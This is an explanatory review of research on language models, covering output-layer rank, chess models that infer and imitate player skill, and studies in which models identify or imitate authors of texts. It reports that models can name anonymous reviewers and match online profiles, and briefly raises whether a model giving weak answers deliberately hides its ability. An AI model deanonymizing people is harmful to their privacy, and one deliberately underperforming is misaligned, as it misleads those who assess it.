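Training places word vectors according to how people use the words, so extra width doesn't guarantee a good arrangement. Chang and McCallum compared GPT-2 Small with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's vectors came closer to satisfying such equations for groups of similar words, but were further from satisfying them for analogies. The largest T5 model they examined was worse than the smallest.

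### Rank in more recent measurements

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested Yang and colleagues' conjecture about natural language. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training text of the Pythia models, counted which words followed each one, and fitted a table directly to the results. The table had rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. It matched the counted frequencies far better than any trained Pythia model did, including one with 12 billion parameters, so most of the models' error on these contexts had a cause other than rank. However, the table had to fit only these contexts, while a model has to use the same word vectors for its whole training text. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a much larger sample.

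Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even random word vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely words, and support this with experiments on random and trained vectors. A forum post, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, describes a network that learned to spread its forecast almost evenly over randomly chosen sets of words, with a small cluster of failures. These results concern typical sets of words, so a model could still have trouble with particular sets, and the likely alternatives in real text are often related in meaning, as king and woman are.

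Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of tables that cover whole continuations instead of only the next word. In a range of open models, low-rank tables approximated these well. The output layer doesn't force this pattern, which was missing from an untrained OLMo model but appeared early in its training. The tables contain the models' own forecasts, so we can't tell from them whether the true probabilities would need a higher rank.

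The width of the output layer still matters for learning. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after a sixteenth of the training text. Even doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 improved benchmark scores slightly.

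They attribute this to the training signal. Each training step computes a correction for every word's score, and these corrections must pass back through the narrow output layer to reach the rest of the network. In model families from GPT-2 to Qwen 3, 95 to 99% of the correction's magnitude was lost on the way. The experiment with eight models cannot separate this effect from the limit on possible forecasts. Godey and Artzi separated the two with a made-up language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent its forecasts, yet a model with 576 dimensions failed to learn it when there were 131,072 symbols. A mixture of softmaxes raises the possible rank but does not remove this obstacle.

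A model can also give probability to the wrong words because it has learned imperfectly. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text in which the previous two words determined the exact probabilities of the next. The models gave some probability to words that could never come next, and their predictions were worse where many words could. Wider vectors helped mainly in those contexts, but so did training on the exact probabilities instead of on one sampled word at a time.

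*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. The newer evidence suggests that rank itself explains little of the error in current models, though particular arrangements of word vectors could still matter. Comparing opposite and adjacent corners of the same analogies in a current base model would test this directly if the prompts made both alternatives equally likely.

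### What later words can repair

When a model reads a text by one of the two authors, the output layer adds loss only briefly. Once "king" appears, the posterior concentrates on the author who would write it, and the layer can represent that author's forecasts. The extra loss in this example is 1 bit for the whole text.

Generated text is more vulnerable. In the exact case, the model writes "queen" or "man" half the time and must then continue from a word that neither author would have written. That word is evidence for some third author, so one flawed forecast can lead the model to misidentify the author for the rest of the text. This happens only if the noun is the first word that distinguishes the two authors. If one would write "the king" and the other "a woman", the article already identifies the author, so the layer never has to favour both nouns at once.

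## Chess players of different strength

Chess players have ratings that measure their strength, whereas no scale measures what kind of writer a novelist is. Websites store chess games as strings of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which a language model can learn to continue. A chess engine can score every move. Researchers can therefore check separately whether a model has recognized the player and whether its moves suit a player of that strength.

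The *Elo rating* summarizes a player's results against other rated players. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals, but are only comparable within one website or federation. Most of the games discussed here come from Lichess, a free website that uses Glicko-2, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human, estimate the chance of winning after each move. A common definition of a *blunder* is a move that lowers this chance by at least 10 percentage points.

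A single move is usually weak evidence of a player's skill. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict a human player's move from the position and both players' ratings. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the network's top prediction in at most 22% of positions.

Training a model for each rating level and picking the one with the lowest loss, as the attribution experiments did with authors, is also unreliable. Tang and colleagues also tested an older set of such models on moves by players rated up to 1600. The model for level 1900 had a perplexity of 4.44, against 4.98 for level 1500 and 5.05 for level 1100, so choosing by loss would have made these players look much stronger than they were.

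### Inferring skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million Lichess games. The training data did not include the players' ratings.

Karvonen then used *linear probes* to look for information about the players' skill in the networks' internal state. A linear probe makes a prediction by multiplying each number in the internal state by a weight and adding up the results. The researcher fits the weights to labelled examples without changing the network. Because a probe can compute so little, its success suggests that the internal state already contains the information in an accessible form.

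The first probes estimated White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35. Their average error was 150 points on a scale from 500 to 3000, which is less precise than it sounds because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900. Always guessing the data set's average of 1690 would be within 210 points for all of those games. A probe on an untrained network with random weights had an average error of only 215 points.

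Karvonen therefore left out the players in the middle and used the probes to classify White as below 1550 or above 2050. The accuracy was 90.5% for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one, against 69.3% and 70.2% for random networks of the same sizes. A probe can pick up surface clues even from a random network, because the network's internal state still carries some trace of the transcript. Training reduced the error rate from about 30% to about 10%. Nobody knows how often an ideal predictor would be right at this point in a game, so the remaining errors could be unavoidable.

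A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses its estimate of the players' skill, Karvonen averaged the internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the difference to the network's state should raise the estimate, and subtracting it should lower the estimate. The table shows the larger network's scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300.

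| Start of the game | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

By the Elo formula, raising the skill estimate added about 23 rating points from the standard position and 230 after random moves. Lowering it subtracted about 490 points from the standard position. General damage to the network could explain some of that loss, although Karvonen kept the edits small enough that over 98% of moves remained legal. Damage can't explain the large gain after random moves.

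Karvonen explains the gain by proposing that the network mistakes the random moves for weak play and continues as weak players would. The skill probe, which had only two classes to choose from, classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. That figure alone doesn't show that the network assigned a high probability to weak players, but the effect of the edit also supports this explanation. The network misidentified a source that was absent from training as a plausible nearest match. Its prediction may even be right for human games, since people who have made 20 terrible moves will probably make more, and it lowers the network's results here only because the test rewards winning.

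### A pool of players that outplays its members

A model trained on many weak players can play better than any of them if it samples at a low temperature. *Sampling temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices when it generates text. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of each choice $w$ becomes

$$p_\tau(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w'}p(w')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a temperature near 0 means almost always taking the most probable choice.

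Suppose players find the best move in a position with probability 0.6 and otherwise make one of four errors, with probability 0.1 each. A model that has learned this exactly also plays the best move 60% of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities, which become 0.36 for the best move and 0.01 for each error. These add up to 0.40, so after rescaling the best move has a probability of $0.36/0.40=0.9$ and each error has 0.025.

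This calculation does not depend on which move is best. If the popular move is a mistake and the best move is one of the four rare ones, the probability of the mistake rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and that of the best move falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Low temperature acts like a vote among the players, correcting errors they make independently but reinforcing errors most of them share.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess in which no player was rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and results but no ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish and forfeited if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

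At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 never exceeded it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in the data if all players face the same positions equally often. Let $R(p_i)$ be the average quality of player $i$'s moves. The quality of moves sampled from the mixture $\bar p$ of $k$ players is then

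$$R(\bar p)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(p_i)\le\max_i R(p_i).$$

Without a lower temperature, the model is only as good as the average player in the pool.

The gain came disproportionately from certain positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. At that temperature, the model still chose Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1.

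This is narrowing, so it can happen even if the model hasn't merged any players. But a player who always makes the pool's most popular move doesn't match anyone in the data, because the weak players all make unpopular errors now and then. In the spelling example, each low-temperature text still matched a real author.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that even a model of a single player would beat that player when sampled at a low temperature, if the player plays perfectly except for occasional random moves. We can't tell from their chess results how much of the gain came from cancelling differences between players and how much from removing each player's own random slips.

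### Why the improvement stopped at 1500

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, players' choices varied less in games with a cap of 1500 than in those with lower caps. Voting helps less when players agree, whether on good moves or bad ones. But these positions came mainly from openings and endgames, and three caps are little evidence of a trend.

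All three models ended up near 1500, so a network of this size might be unable to play much better. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, provide some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. They took the three capped models and the larger of Karvonen's networks, which has the same number of parameters as the capped models but learned from games without a cap, and trained copies of each further on games by individual grandmasters. The copies of Karvonen's network played clearly better than the copies of the capped models.

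In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the vote with errors they controlled. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each got some of the facts wrong at random. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct answer doesn't need a majority, because if 20 experts give it and the other 80 scatter over many different wrong answers, it is still the most common answer.

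Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. Voting can fail when they do. A model can still do better than each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, the mixture prediction gives more weight to the experts on each subject. The proof for temperature 1 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone faces the same questions equally often.

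Frisoni and colleagues argue that models trained on many players at once collapse into "mode-averaged behavior" and suppress rare but effective moves. Training on many players doesn't by itself have this effect on a model with enough capacity. In their games against Stockfish, however, the models always played the most probable move, which removes rare choices even when the model's predictions are perfect. Sampling from a pooled model at temperature 1 would show whether it had lost the rare moves or still predicted them without playing them.

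### Telling the model the rating

Maia-2's only inputs are the current position and both players' ratings, so it doesn't have to infer skill from earlier moves. The ratings work much like the source label that some language models receive at the top of a document. Each player's rating is given as one of 11 ranges, from below 1100 to 2000 or more.

One model with this input is at least as accurate as separate models for different levels. Tang and colleagues tested separate models on three groups of players, and the best one for each group predicted an average of 52.4% of moves. A version of Maia-2 trained on the same set of games predicted 52.7%, and the full version, trained on more data, predicted 53.3%. A shared network therefore doesn't have to blend players of different strength.

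The single model's predictions also change more steadily with skill than the separate models' do. Its probability for the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate models. In about 22% of positions, its top choice was a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2, when it plays like a weak player, represents the position less well or represents it equally well and chooses a different move. They used 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check on the board, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. For each concept and skill setting, they trained a linear probe on Maia-2's internal state. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every setting, compared with 50% for guessing.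 Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

The quality of the moves changed much more. In the positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4% in the highest band they reported. They then tried two ways to recover the better moves. The first retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities. The second left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model chose the best move.

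| Rating given to the model | Original | Features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead raised the lowest band to only 16.3%. Retraining the last layer only on internal states from the highest setting raised the lowest band to 80.0%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on training on low-skill states.

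### How the selection shapes the result

The range from 14.4% to 89.4% applies only to positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, finds the best move at the highest, and never switches back in between. Accuracy on these positions is therefore 0% at the lowest setting and 100% at the highest. The lower figure is above 0% because the band below 1200 contains two settings, and the upper figure is below 100% because the table's top band leaves out the highest setting. About half of the positions where Maia-2 switched to the best move also met the blunder requirement. Combined with the 22% that Tang and colleagues found, this suggests that roughly one position in nine would qualify.

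The selection is reasonable for studying how skill changes a move, since positions where the move stays the same can't show that effect. But it also makes the retraining easier. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, on positions where the best move acts on that concept. For a concept such as "the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders", the best move in every training and test position deals with that piece, usually by capturing it. The new layer can learn this rule, and then mainly has to select which of the player's pieces makes the capture.

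Jiao and colleagues also applied the retrained layers to positions selected for other concepts, where the results were worse than with the original layer in all but the lowest band. They take this as evidence that the layers had not simply learned to play better in general. It also fits the idea that each layer had learned what kind of move to expect. The 82.8% therefore shows that low-skill states contain enough information to find the move once the kind of move is known, but not that Maia-2 would find it as often without that help.

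The network's design also makes the steady probe accuracy less surprising. Maia-2 first processes the board without any rating and adds the rating only in the last two blocks before the output. Those blocks would have to remove facts about the board for a probe to miss them. Tang and colleagues had already found that simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, were equally easy to probe at every skill setting. But Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to probe at higher settings, so the internal state at a low setting seems to contain less about who is winning. None of the 172 concepts covers that judgement.

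### What imitating a weak player involves

When Maia-2 blunders at a low strength setting, it is predicting that a player of that strength would blunder. The results of Jiao and colleagues make it unlikely that the model failed to represent the threat. To predict both weak and strong players with one set of weights, it needs to represent the threats that strong players respond to and learn which of them weak players tend to miss. A real beginner who misses a threat may not have seen it, so the model can match a beginner's moves without matching what the beginner knows.

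The output understates what the model could do with a different label or prompt, as did the false answers that language models gave after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Jiao and colleagues note that their experiments don't show that language models use the same mechanism, or that a model that gives a weak answer is deliberately hiding its ability.

A higher rating changes which layers of the model matter, as well as the final choice between moves. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a version of Maia-3, the successor that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer*. This version has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman disabled the heads one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a particular move. As the rating given to the model rose from 700 to 2500,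 the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces.

The depth also increased for blunders, which became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift doesn't just reflect a move becoming more probable. Maia-3 receives the rating at its first layer, so skill can affect its whole computation, whereas in Maia-2 it affects only the last two blocks. Litman measured which parts of the network influence a move, not which facts about the board they contain, so the findings are compatible with steady probe accuracy.

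### Strong players are harder to imitate

Players with the same rating still differ from one another. Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, which may give clues to a player's plans and weaknesses. Monroe and colleagues report that it predicted 57.1% of moves in a test set of fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The improvement can't be attributed to the earlier positions alone, because Maia-3 also has a different design and more parameters, and Maia-2 was trained on slower games.

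A model given a strong player's rating can still play well below it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, with both players' ratings at the start of each. They then had it play people on Lichess, giving it the opponent's rating as its own. Sampling at temperature 1, it performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500.

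When the network always played its most probable move, with its own rating set to 2500, this rose to 2260. So random slips account for at most about a third of the shortfall. The rest seems to come from a limit on what the network can compute. A grandmaster's move often depends on working out a long sequence of replies. If the network can't do that in a single pass, it has to spread its forecast over several plausible moves, even when it has the player's strength right and the grandmaster would confidently choose one of them.

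Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then let Allie search possible continuations before each move, and search longer in positions where it predicted that a human would stop to think. Its performance against the 2500-rated players rose to 2528, although its move predictions and its judgement of positions still came entirely from human games.

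## Guessing who wrote a human text

The chess studies were mostly about one trait, the player's strength. Prose contains clues to many of its writer's traits, such as job, home town, first language and opinions, and language models can now sometimes use these clues to identify the writer by name.

In 2024, GPT-3.5 could tell whether a dating-site user was male or female with 86% accuracy from about 300 words of their essays on the site. It also did well on ethnicity and education, but its forecasts of whether the user was over 30 were no better than always giving the proportions for the whole site.

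### From traits to names

Later work tried to identify individuals. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched online profiles that belonged to the same person, and measured success by recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of people with a true match whom the method matches correctly, and *precision* is the share of the method's answers that are right. If 100 people have a match, and a method gives answers for 70 of them and gets 63 right, its recall is 63% and its precision is 90%. A method can raise its precision by giving no answer in doubtful cases, but this lowers its recall.

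At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' best recall for matching LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. When they split people's Reddit histories into two halves a year apart and matched the halves, recall was 67%. An older technique that compares lists of attributes stayed below 1% on both tasks. Recall from comments about films was much lower, at 8.5% overall, and ranged from 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48% for those with ten or more. As they point out, recall is probably lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous, because the Hacker News users in the test had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles.

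Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous, unpublished reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so identifying one reviewer would take about 11.7 bits even with the full list. At the very rough rates derived earlier from attribution experiments, 70 tokens of a blog or 700 of a news story provide that much evidence.

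Much of the evidence about who wrote a text is in its subject matter. When a public review cited the reviewer's own work, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time, compared with 17% otherwise. For 34 recent papers, another Claude model, Opus 5.5, named an author in 12% of cases from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

The model also has to be familiar with the writer. Desai and colleagues separately asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated unknown. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also attribute quotations more accurately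 when the author is more famous.

### Writers the model doesn't know

In the experiments with synthetic sources, a predictor given text from an unknown source became confident that it came from the nearest known source. Fable 5.2 mostly avoids this error when guessing human authors. When Desai and colleagues asked about each Reddit comment five times, it gave the same name every time for 32.6% of comments, and the right name every time for 25%. So only about 8% of comments got the same wrong name every time. The other wrong answers varied between runs, which suggests that the model's posterior was spread over many people rather than concentrated on one wrong author.

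When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. In only 0.3% of its answers did it name the wrong author with a confidence of 80% or more.

Texts written by AI come closer to the synthetic result, probably because there are few possible authors. Fable 5.2 almost always recognized the company behind a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and tended to name an older model from the same company instead. It also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output, which would make the styles similar and could explain the error.

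### Three exam answers

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines a case where style suggests the wrong author. An extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote that happiness has many interpretations, and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within, and mentioned having a home, food, a car and a phone. A 45-year-old man wrote that happiness meant having no worries and having season tickets for the hockey.

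Lee ran 1,081 sessions with six models. In most of them, the model saw all three answers and had to match them to the three writers' ages and genders. Random matching gets a third of the answers right on average. The table also shows the results when Lee described the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, or reminded the model that writers may adapt to their audience. In the last column, the model had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of ages.

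| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Accuracy with exam label | Accuracy with reminder | Teenager's age, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 69% | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 61% | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 33% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 29% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 21% | 18% | 0% |

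Without a label or reminder, Fable 5 attributed the teenager's answer to the teenager in 33 of 36 sessions. DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42, attributing the answer to the woman in 25 and to the older man in 13.

### An unusual teenager

Lee's explanation is that the models treat formal, hedged writing as a sign of age. That could be perfectly good inference. Suppose that 10% of teenagers and 40% of people in each adult group write formally. If the three writers are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the teenager wrote a formal answer is

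$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.4+0.4}\approx 0.11.$$

The matching task makes it even less likely that the teenager wrote the formal answer. If he did, both adults must have written casually, and accounting for this lowers the probability to about 8%. An ideal reader with only this clue would get Lee's case wrong but would do well on most other texts by using the same rule.

One real error is ignoring the setting. Students in an exam are writing for a teacher, so formality there is weaker evidence of age. If 40% of teenagers also write formally in exams, the probability that a formal writer is a teenager rises from 11% to a third. The exam label should therefore have helped, but Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%, and no other model's changed detectably. Lee suggests that Fable 5 took the description of the setting as a description of the writers, but did not test this. The model already had the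 writers' ages, so the label was no reason to think they were older.

The reminder about audience clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 made no mistakes in 24 sessions with it. But the reminder's example was a student writing for a teacher, which nearly reveals the answer. The same reminder might make a model less accurate on more typical texts, where the formal writer is one of the adults.

The other error is overconfidence. In the example above, an ideal reader gives each adult less than 50%, far below DeepSeek V4's average of 88%. DeepSeek V4's choices also varied too much to justify that figure. It departed from its usual choice for the teenager's text in 17 of 42 sessions, although only the order of the three answers changed between sessions. When Lee asked for a probability for each writer instead of a single choice, DeepSeek V4 gave the right writer 25% on average. That implies an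 average log loss of at least 2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for giving each writer a third.

Accuracy fell sharply when Lee removed the list of ages, even though Lee accepted any estimate within three years of 17 or any range that included it. Lee concludes that the list had hidden how poor the models' estimates were. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the drop. A reader with only three sentences should guess close to the average age of people who write such things, and that guess will be too high for almost any 17-year-old. Lee scored only the estimates for the teenager in this test, so the results don't show whether the models did better on the adults.

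These results come from three texts about one topic, and the formal teenager and casual older man are deliberate exceptions to the stereotype. Lee did not test human readers for comparison. The many sessions show how consistently each model guesses about these texts, but not how accurate its guesses would be for other writers.

They can't measure calibration either. A reader who is two-thirds sure about one text may give the same answer in every session, and so be right every time or never. The close match between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy could therefore be a coincidence. The results of Desai and colleagues are better evidence about calibration because they cover more than 18,000 different texts.

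### The answer and the inference behind it

A model can predict a text well without naming its author, as long as what it has inferred about the author affects its predictions. Answering "who wrote this?" is a different task. The reply usually names one candidate and leaves out the rest of the posterior, and post-training may have taught the assistant not to guess at personal traits.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the answers in 15 of Lee's sessions, sometimes explaining that a writing sample does not reliably reveal age or gender. Twelve of these refusals came after the exam label. The software around a model also affects how often it answers. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they queried it directly. The model seems unlikely to have recognized so many fewer writers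 through Claude Code.

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a research proposal, treats a model's answers as only a lower bound on what it has inferred about an author. The model may be unable to put an inference into words, or nobody may think to ask. But an answer can also include inferences that the model doesn't use for prediction. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had slight knowledge of, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. A model that predicts the next word in a single pass can't do this extra reasoning.

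Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, compared the answers of three small assistants with their internal states. Simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users. When a user then asked directly what race, age or gender they were, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, chose "Asian" for Gemma 2 in 98.8% of the conversations with Asian stereotypes and in 7.4% of neutral ones.

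Gemma's internal state also shifted when users had stated who they were. If white users gave their race at the start and then mentioned another group's stereotypical interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. If a user had not stated their race, an ideal reader might reasonably raise the probability that the user was Asian after several mentions of foods like miso soup, but an explicit statement should be much stronger evidence than food preferences.

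The probe may have responded to any Asian theme in the conversation, though, rather than to the model's belief about the user, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained it on introductions, most of which stated a group outright. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that simple features of the input text largely explained some of the results.

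The models' written responses are better evidence that such inferences affect their output. After a conversation full of Asian stereotypes, Llama 3.1 answered a request for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. Neplenbroek and colleagues found such effects to be significant only for some groups and models. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which models ranked texts without any information about the writers. After adjustment for features such as topic, length and sentiment, the rankings by models from all three providers still favoured writers aged 65 and over and disfavoured those aged 25 to 34. The models may have inferred the writers' ages, or responded to some quality of the writing that varies with age.

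A test based on prediction loss would not require asking the model anything. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler features, to make the model treat one person's text as someone else's. The increase in loss would show how much the inference about the author had helped the model predict the text. For Lee's three answers, a simpler test would put each writer's age and gender above each text in turn and compare a base model's loss on the text. Bayes' rule would convert the differences in loss into the probabilities implied by the model's predictions, which could be compared with the assistant's stated 88%.

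## Writing in the style of one person

A model that has inferred who is writing should also be able to write like that person, if it uses that inference. An ideal predictor can, because generating a text is equivalent to sampling one author from its posterior and then sampling a text by that author. Given three reviews by one person, it generates a fourth with the same distribution as the person's real fourth review. Individual imitations may be unlike the writer, because three reviews leave some doubt about who the writer is, but across many writers the imitations should pass a test of authorship as often as genuine texts do. Regression to the mean doesn't change this, because it affects single best estimates and these texts are samples.

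### A hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran such a test on Amazon product reviews. They measured style with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) and places texts by the same person close together. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Among 2,144 reviewers, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people 0.371. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pairs, so they counted an imitation as a success if it was less than 0.265 from the person's own reviews.

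The researchers chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style from this pool and split six reviews by each into two sets of three. Each prompt contained one set and asked for a review of a product from another category. The simple version of the prompt only told the model to learn the style, while the longer version listed aspects of style and prohibited copying. Six models available in January 2026 each wrote 400 reviews, or 2,400 in total. The table shows how many imitations succeeded and how many sentences exactly matched one in the samples.

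| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, longer prompt | Success, overall | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

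Gemini's lead comes largely from copying. It copied nearly four sentences per review across the 200 reviews it wrote with each prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches between the two sets of genuine reviews. They also scored how similar two sentences are by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the number that appear in either. For example, one reviewer wrote that "convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" and kept the rest, which scores 0.5. The highest score for each reviewer averaged 0.92 with the simple prompt and 0.90 with the longer one, compared with 0.33 between a reviewer's own two sets.

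GPT 5.2, by contrast, repeated too little. It repeated only two sentences with the simple prompt, even though that prompt didn't forbid copying. People reuse their favourite phrases, so a good predictor of a particular person would reuse some of them too.

The test is somewhat harsher than it looks. It included only people for whom any two genuine reviews fell below the threshold, and nothing available to a model indicated that these people were unusually consistent. But most pairs of reviews by the same author in the wider pool also fall below the threshold, so the selection can't explain success rates near zero.

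### Everyday writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models on 400 ordinary writers of news, emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write the summarized text. A classifier trained on genuine texts then ranked the possible authors. The table shows how often the right person was in the classifier's top five, for genuine texts and for Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations.

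| Kind of text | Candidate authors | Genuine text | Imitation with five samples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |

The imitations of news look almost perfect even without any samples, because journalists tend to cover their own subjects and the summary is often enough to identify them. Adding samples closed about 60% of the gap between the last column (written without samples) and the genuine texts for news and emails, 33% for blogs and 23% for forum posts. By this fairer measure, informal writing was harder to imitate even after allowing for the subject. A second classifier, which judged whether an imitation and the real text had the same author, accepted 96% of Gemini's emails but only 21% of its blog posts.

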